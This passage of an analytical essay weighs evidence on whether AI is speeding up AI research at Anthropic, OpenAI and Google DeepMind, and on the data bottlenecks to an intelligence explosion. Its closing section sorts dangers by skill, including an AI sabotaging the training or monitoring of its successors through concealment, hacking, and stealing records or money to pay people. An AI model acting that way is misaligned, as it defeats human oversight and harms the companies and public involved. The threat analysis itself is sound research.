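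METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If it is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted it, and METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

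Companies also choose how to describe their own numbers. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but it matters when a company has tied a safety commitment to a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

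### A late start on reasoning

The timing of the acceleration is evidence against the view that AI caused most of it. Anthropic's trend breaks in October 2025, but a model released then contained improvements that researchers had found months earlier, when engineers' code output had only begun to climb. Most of the rise in AI's share of the work came afterwards. METR also thinks that something other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration, and that AI's contribution grew later.

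The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that began in 2024, that the other cause might be large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic may just have benefited from later than OpenAI did. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress showed no such jump then, but it doubled in speed about a year later, with a similarly sudden change of slope between two roughly straight lines. Nobody attributed the 2024 jump to AI coding agents, which were too weak at the time.

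Epoch AI confirms the first half of this account. The best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. A separate Epoch AI analysis found acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting, so the result fits the idea that a change in training caused the acceleration.

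Anthropic's trend should now continue in a straight line at the new slope if nostalgebraist is right, but it should keep getting steeper as AI takes on more of the research if AI-made improvements are driving the trend. One year of scattered model releases is too little data to tell a straight line from a gentle curve, so the next year of scores will be more informative than the last.

### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

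Benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks, and a company can train its models to do well on them. Pachocki proposes an older measure, pretraining loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss over a long test text is called the log-perplexity, and a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on.

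The loss values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The right-hand column converts them into the probability the model typically gives the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
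| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these data. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

This is surprising because the usual scaling laws predict that the fall should slow down. In their common form,

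loss = *E* + *a* × *K*^(−*b*)

Here *K* is effective training computation, the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because some of any text is unpredictable, and *a* and *b* are constants. Suppose a model's loss is 0.40 above *E* and each tenfold increase in *K* removes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first tenfold increase cuts the loss by 0.040, the second by 0.036 and the third by 0.032. If *K* grows by the same factor every year, the loss therefore falls by less each year.

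For the loss to fall seven times as fast on the same curve, *K* would have to grow by at least seven times as many powers of ten each year. If *K* grew tenfold a year before 2026, it would now have to be growing at least ten-million-fold a year, which is very hard to believe. Either effective pretraining at OpenAI grew much more slowly than tenfold a year before 2026, or new methods have changed the curve itself, or the measurement is flawed.

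There is good evidence that pretraining nearly stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from post-training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025 that predicted text about as well as the later GPT-5.5. The first part of the 2026 improvement therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to the level of GPT-4.5.

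The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that does not depend on AI having helped. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied everything its researchers had found in the meantime, and then used chips that had been available before there was a run worth doing. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be long enough for a larger run lasting three or four months.

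The size of the ratio fits this account. The fitted lines give an average fall in loss of roughly 0.05 a year over the whole period of about four years, and the recent pace is only about three times that. A company that saves up two years of improvements and releases them together will show a flat line followed by a steep one, even if its researchers worked at a constant speed. But a backlog can explain a steep fall only for a limited time, so it will be a poor explanation if the loss continues to drop at the 2026 rate through 2027.

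OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary fits more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the models after the change would look worse than they are, and progress in the flat years would look slower than it was. That would exaggerate the sevenfold ratio but would not produce the fall in 2026, provided the later models all used the same tokenizer.

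### Better prediction and better research

A falling loss matters to the feedback loop only if it makes models better researchers, and loss and research ability are only loosely related. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

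There is now also a mismatch in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index, MCI, have not broken from theirs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses MCI to compare public models. A Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. A better base model that gains less from longer outputs could end up on the old capability trend.

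Anthropic's record shows an acceleration in tested capabilities, while OpenAI's shows one in pretraining that the capability indexes do not yet reflect. Pachocki says that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. That he places this in the future suggests that AI-made discoveries were not already the main cause of the 2026 fall.

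### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind provides the best evidence that heavy use of AI need not speed up progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, according to the technology site Decrypt.

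Google DeepMind also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, which is the share of code written by AI. If an engineer tells Claude what to write, corrects it twice and approves the result, the code counts toward Anthropic's 80%, while the same change at Google DeepMind would count toward the 88%. Neither figure can measure how automated research is unless both companies report both figures.

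In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He may have meant something as loose as Ord's definition, which covers cases where people do nearly all the work. AI's contribution may also have grown during the autumn, when Google released four models in seven weeks. His remark is weaker evidence than the index, but the two are compatible even if AI's contribution did not grow. Research tends to get harder, so a steady trend in the index may already include a good deal of help from AI, without which progress would have slowed.

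The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's figures. Any estimate of how much AI has sped up research depends on an assumption about what would have happened without AI. METR compares recent progress with the earlier trend, which underestimates AI's contribution if progress would otherwise have slowed. The comparison overestimates it if a backlog of human ideas or a new kind of training would have sped up progress anyway.

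### Better methods, larger runs and more experiments

More computing power, rather than better methods, could explain the progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, largely rules out one version of this explanation for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. METR reached a similar view from internal data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

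It is still unclear whether people or AI found the better methods. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because a company needs chips to test ideas as well as to train the final model. A company could find better methods sooner, without any help from AI, by doubling the chips available for experiments while keeping its training runs the same size.

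Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the two influences with a formula from Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If labour and research computing power both rise to 1.9 times what they would otherwise have been, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. A rise in labour alone would make progress 1.9^0.55, or 1.42, times as fast, so AI labour accounts for slightly less than half of the extra speed. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%, while METR's figure is 80%.

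Only the 1.42 counts in judging a software intelligence explosion, because the next doubling of research labour would have to work with the same stock of chips. An explanation of the past year could fairly attribute the rest to AI too, if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers so productive.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

AI can speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion. A better search engine also speeds up research, but that research doesn't lead to ever better search engines. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss a model of how AI may accelerate AI research, and ask whether the feedback could sustain the acceleration without a growing supply of researchers or chips.

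A simple version of this test uses Chan and colleagues' growth equation. Let *s* be AI's weight in research labour, so that doubling software quality multiplies the labour available by 2^*s*. The value of *s* is 1 if AI does all the research and 0 if it does none. With a fixed number of people, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λs*−*β*), where *A* is software quality. The growth rate therefore rises only if *s* is larger than *β*/*λ*, which is 1 divided by the returns to research effort. With Chan and colleagues' values, this threshold is 0.72. If the returns are below 1, the growth rate does not rise even with full automation.

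The company records allow a guess at where AI was in late 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. That is a little over five doublings of training efficiency at the earlier pace of one every 4.5 months. If AI's help went from nothing to a 1.7-fold speed-up over the same period, each doubling of software quality raised the pace of research by about 10%. But each doubling also makes new ideas harder to find, which halves the pace on Chan and colleagues' figures. Together, these figures put AI's weight at about 10%, far below 72%.

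A yearly average might hide a recent surge, but even if the entire 1.7-fold speed-up had appeared in the last three months, each doubling would have raised the pace by only about 50%, not the required 100%. The current acceleration therefore still depends on companies adding researchers and chips. All these figures are imprecise, and the halving in particular comes from years when the numbers of both people and chips were growing quickly.

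AI's weight could rise fast, since the share of Anthropic's research work that needs only high-level supervision went from 1% to 26% in five months, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Chips may be the harder constraint. If research labour contributes only 55% of progress, as in Greenblatt's formula, the effective value of *λ* falls from 1.40 to 0.77, below *β*. With these figures, the acceleration would fade even if AI took over every research task at Anthropic, unless the company kept buying hardware.

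## Skills that retraining may not supply

Nearly all the evidence of faster progress comes from things an AI company can measure on its own computers, such as benchmark scores, merged code and prediction errors. Even if frozen models speed up AI research and each generation trains a better successor, those successors might improve only at skills they can practise inside a data centre.

### Repeatable as well as checkable

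Patel made this argument in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asked why models had improved much more slowly at computer use, such as ordering goods or filing taxes through ordinary websites, than at coding or mathematics, even though the results are easy to check. One reason is a shortage of visual training data. Patel thinks people underrate a second reason, that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from exactly the same starting point.

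Coding tasks have this property. A company can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature, then train the model to do more of what the successful agents did. It can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead. That takes a lot of labour today, but Patel expects AI to do this work as it gets better at coding.

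Politics and company-building are much harder to imitate. A campaign manager waits months to find out whether a strategy worked, and can't rerun the election with one speech changed to see if the speech mattered. AI companies are betting that general skills from millions of practice tasks will carry over to such work. Patel considers it an open question whether they will.

He also complains that companies discard their most useful data. By his estimate, 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, which does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet deployment is when a model is used in real organisations and makes its real mistakes. Some of this waste is deliberate. Forethought points out that AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

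### Moving a session into the weights

A large enough context window could in principle hold six months of experience in a job, but the memory required makes this difficult. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Patel calculates that each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes, so a million-token session would need 320 gigabytes. Pretraining compresses text far more, storing only about 0.075 bits in the weights per token of training text.

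Patel therefore wants to move what a model learned in a session into weights that all users share. One method is on-policy self-distillation, which uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" has the whole session in its context, and the "student" has only the task. The student attempts the task, and training reduces the difference *D* between the two copies' predictions, added up over every token of the student's answer:

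Σ *D*[ *p*(next token | task, answer so far), *p*(next token | session, task, answer so far) ]

If the session is empty, the two predictions are identical and the student learns nothing, just as a model gains nothing from training on an unselected sample of its own text. If the session is useful, the student gets a correction at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might give one reward for the whole attempt. Suppose the session revealed that a storage system corrupts large files. The teacher might give a 90% probability to splitting the file, and the student only 20%. Training raises the student's probability, and later versions split the file without needing the session.

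Patel's picture of late 2027 involves retraining between versions. An AI works alongside someone for a week, the person gives it a thumbs up or down, and the company distils the successful weeks into the base model. If the weights change only at the end of the week, the result is a series of frozen models with a one-week cycle. The new element is that each version would be trained on many kinds of real work. Cursor already retrains its models every few hours, but on one kind of feedback from all its users.

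Early results are promising but mixed. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's demonstration in place of a session. Their model learned new tasks better than one that only imitated the demonstrations, forgot less, and acquired several skills in sequence without getting worse at earlier ones. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) comes closer to Patel's proposal, with a method that alternates between extracting lessons from a deployed model's work and distilling them into its weights.

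*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) reports, however, that performance can fall over successive rounds. That matters for a weekly cycle, which would mean about fifty rounds a year. The paper attributes the decline to teachers that only correct the student's own attempts, which improves single decisions but doesn't show how experience should guide a whole task. Gains lasted when the student instead learned from complete attempts that drew on the experience. The formula also doesn't check whether the teacher is right, so Byrnes's worry about inherited mistakes applies here too.

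### The Goodhart Singularity

Patel's June essay leaves open how much AIs can learn from practice in a data centre. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that such practice falls far short of what is needed, and that even fully automated AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence across all fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In Reed's view, an AI that improved itself in isolation would score ever higher on its own tests without improving as much at the real tasks those tests represent.

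Reed claims that models become good at what they practise. They could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being close to able to practise law. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a frontier model. Reed doubts that companies would need so many separate fixes if training produced a general ability that improved everything.

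Reed then argues that companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet is full of code, which is programmers' actual work, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Training on those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says better sample efficiency would not solve this, because a learner that needs a thousandth as much data still needs some.

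Someone has to judge the results of a simulation, and automatic judges make mistakes. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. Simulation also can't supply facts that don't exist until people act, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers, for example, reveal what they want by choosing among real products, so no simulator can look up their choices beforehand. The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed hold a related view. As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

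The point about markets is persuasive for elections and new products, but less so for engineering, where much of what matters is physics. The claim about missing data would also imply that people can't learn new jobs, since they start with no record of having done them. Yet people manage with general skills, written advice and a few months of experience. If an AI could learn that efficiently, the lack of data would delay it by months, so Reed's argument depends on sample efficiency more than he acknowledges.

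### Forethought's four bottlenecks

Forethought replied in September 2026 to the general worry about data, taking four possible bottlenecks in turn.

Today's algorithms would need millions of examples of every job to learn it, but Forethought expects automated AI researchers to invent an algorithm that learns at least as efficiently as people do. The same learning algorithm can work for very different tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess is useless at Go. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but it also works for string theory. If a thousand people in each job recorded their work for four months, they would give such an algorithm about 300 years of experience of that job.

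AI progress has relied on exponential growth in training data, which can't continue for long. Forethought answers that software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and that researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. But it concedes that software progress might be half as fast if training computation stopped growing, a problem Chan and colleagues also raised. Forethought reasonably classes this as a shortage of computing power, but it would still halve the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues' value of 1.39 would drop to about 0.7, and the explosion would fade.

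**The human ceiling.** Above human level, companies could no longer use human experts to improve their data, and AI would have to create better examples than any it had seen. It could do this by thinking longer about each example, or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought expects the loss of human help to slow every step by a similar proportion. Two steps that would have taken four months and one month might take six months and one and a half, so progress would still accelerate.

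Models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and one AI-written paper won't be enough while models learn so inefficiently. AI might therefore match human researchers on the methods it inherited but fall behind them on its own inventions. This is a milder form of the problem Byrnes raised about a textbook on a wholly new science. Forethought thinks AI can overcome it by writing many varied examples for the next generation to train on, though this would take some time.

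The last two answers assume that the handicap stays roughly constant. On Chan and colleagues' figures, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. A handicap that made every doubling take 50% longer would not change that ratio. But if the handicap grew by more than about 31% with each doubling, the doublings would stop getting shorter. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap but no measurements. It says it would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

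Forethought is less confident about the period before the explosion, when data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Reed gives this possible delay more weight in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of research projects depend on knowledge that people have never written down. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for frontier developers, says in the same article that the supply of experts limits how fast he can build those environments.

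Forethought guesses that after the explosion, AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year. However, companies might refuse to hand over their data. In Forethought's example, three firms each earn $1 a year. If all of them sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third firm takes $4 because it controls the scarce data. Each firm would therefore like to be the last to hold out. Forethought thinks exclusive deals, in which the trained AI works only for the firm that supplied the data, would usually solve this.

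### Can the loop discover how to learn from less data?

Forethought's answer to the first bottleneck depends on AI inventing a system that learns much more efficiently. If frozen models can do that, the loop could start without continual learning and would produce it later, as Kokotajlo assumed in *AI 2027*. If they can't, Reed is right about most skills outside the data centre.

The gap is enormous. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Bigger models learn more from each token, but the usual scaling laws limit how much this can help. In the 2022 law known as Chinchilla,

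loss = *E* + *a*/*N*^0.34 + *b*/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens, and *E*, *a* and *b* are constants. When a developer divides computation between the two in the best way, the term for weights is about 82% as large as the term for data. An infinitely large model would make the first term vanish, so the second could grow by 82% before the loss returned to its old value. That saves a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which agrees with the podcast's figure of roughly ten. Closing a gap of 100,000 or more requires different methods.

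Extra computation can replace some data. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of models with 18 billion weights in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. This tenfold reduction in data came within a few weeks of work, but it requires much more computation, and chips are the scarce resource in a software intelligence explosion.

In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether AI agents can find such methods. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a program that trains a tiny language model, and allowed them up to 100 ten-minute experiments. In one of nine tasks, the agents had to get the model to a fixed quality with as few training tokens as possible. The best result cut the number from 399 million to 152 million. A conventional program that could only adjust preset options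 cut it to just 388 million, so the agents must have done more than tune settings.

Some of the gain lasted in longer training. Chen and colleagues retrained one of the winning programs for an hour, and after 30 minutes it had used 43% fewer tokens than the original needed for the same quality. The original overtook it at about 51 minutes, probably because the winning program's schedule had cut the size of its training steps almost to nothing by minute 27. A researcher could correct that. A more serious limitation is that the token count includes repeated text. The whole collection held about 631 million tokens, and the winning program had processed a billion by minute 30, so at that stage it was learning faster from the same text rather than learning from less text.

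A 2.6-fold saving is impressive for 100 short experiments. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about twelve such savings in succession. Each would have to still work in large models, and none could be harder to find than the last. Agents can build on earlier discoveries to some extent. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of ideas from all nine tasks, the agent combined and adapted them into a better model of the same size.

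The agents may be better at combining known ideas than at inventing the new kind of learner that Forethought's argument depends on. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect had several models try to train a small language model in fewer steps, without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) therefore expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, but doesn't expect this to make the models they build dramatically different in nature.

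By November, Patel had become much more optimistic about automated research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI research rewards persistence and the ability to connect existing ideas, which are current models' strengths. He says the transformer could have appeared two years earlier because researchers already had many of the ideas behind it.

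Patel also answers Reed's question of how researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one. They could measure how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or test whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Such tests measure fast learning itself, so they are harder to pass through narrow practice. They don't cover skills such as those needed for a political career, where feedback is slower and less reliable than in a game.

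He and a Princeton student compared datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could presumably continue these improvements. But the finding also means that much of the past progress came from better data rather than from models that can learn from less of it.

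A reader of Forethought's essay raised a narrower version of Yarrow's chicken-and-egg argument. Keeping research taste up to date in a moving field may require human-like sample efficiency. If so, the loop would need that efficiency before it could speed up enough to invent it. Forethought expects people to keep doing the parts of research with the least data during the transition. That seems a workable answer while humans still understand the field, but the loop would then run partly at human speed.

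Continual learning might not require changing weights in use. Forethought describes a frozen model whose weights contain a general method of learning, while its temporary internal activity holds everything it has learned in use. Present in-context learning is a weak version of this. A strong version might take an architectural advance as large as the transformer, but frozen models could search for it and their successors could use it. So the loop does not logically require continual learning. It is much less certain that the loop would produce it soon, and the best direct evidence is a 2.6-fold saving in a tiny model.

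### Dangers that do not need broad skill

Reed argues that a sealed-off AI could not, for example, cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized killer drones or run a very large company. Other dangers require much less ability. Forethought expects the training data in an explosion to favour AI research and neighbouring skills such as software engineering, mathematics and cyber operations. Neither Reed nor Forethought sorts the dangers by skill, but their arguments suggest a rough way to do so.

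| Danger | Main skills | Practice inside a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Easy, on copies of real software |
| Sabotaging the training or monitoring of successors | AI research, coding, concealment | Mostly possible |
| One company gaining a huge private lead in AI | AI research | Mostly possible |
| Developing new physical weapons | Science, engineering, testing | Partly possible |
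| Taking control of a government by political means | Persuasion, judgement, alliances | Very limited |

Reed concludes that AI policy may be wrong to focus on automated research and on companies' internal use of AI. That conclusion doesn't follow for the first three dangers, which could arise before a model had learned any ordinary job. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET at Georgetown University, warns that highly automated AI research could cause major strategic surprise.

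Narrow skills could also help a model acquire broad ones. An AI that was superhuman at hacking could steal the business records that companies refuse to sell, and one that could earn or steal money could pay people to do what it could not. Neither ability would give an AI years of practice at politics, but both would weaken the protection that Reed thinks the shortage of data provides.

If broad skills require wide deployment, governments and the public would see the models at work in many industries while those skills were still developing. They would have less warning of a model that became superhuman at cyberattacks or AI research, because that could happen entirely inside the company that built it.
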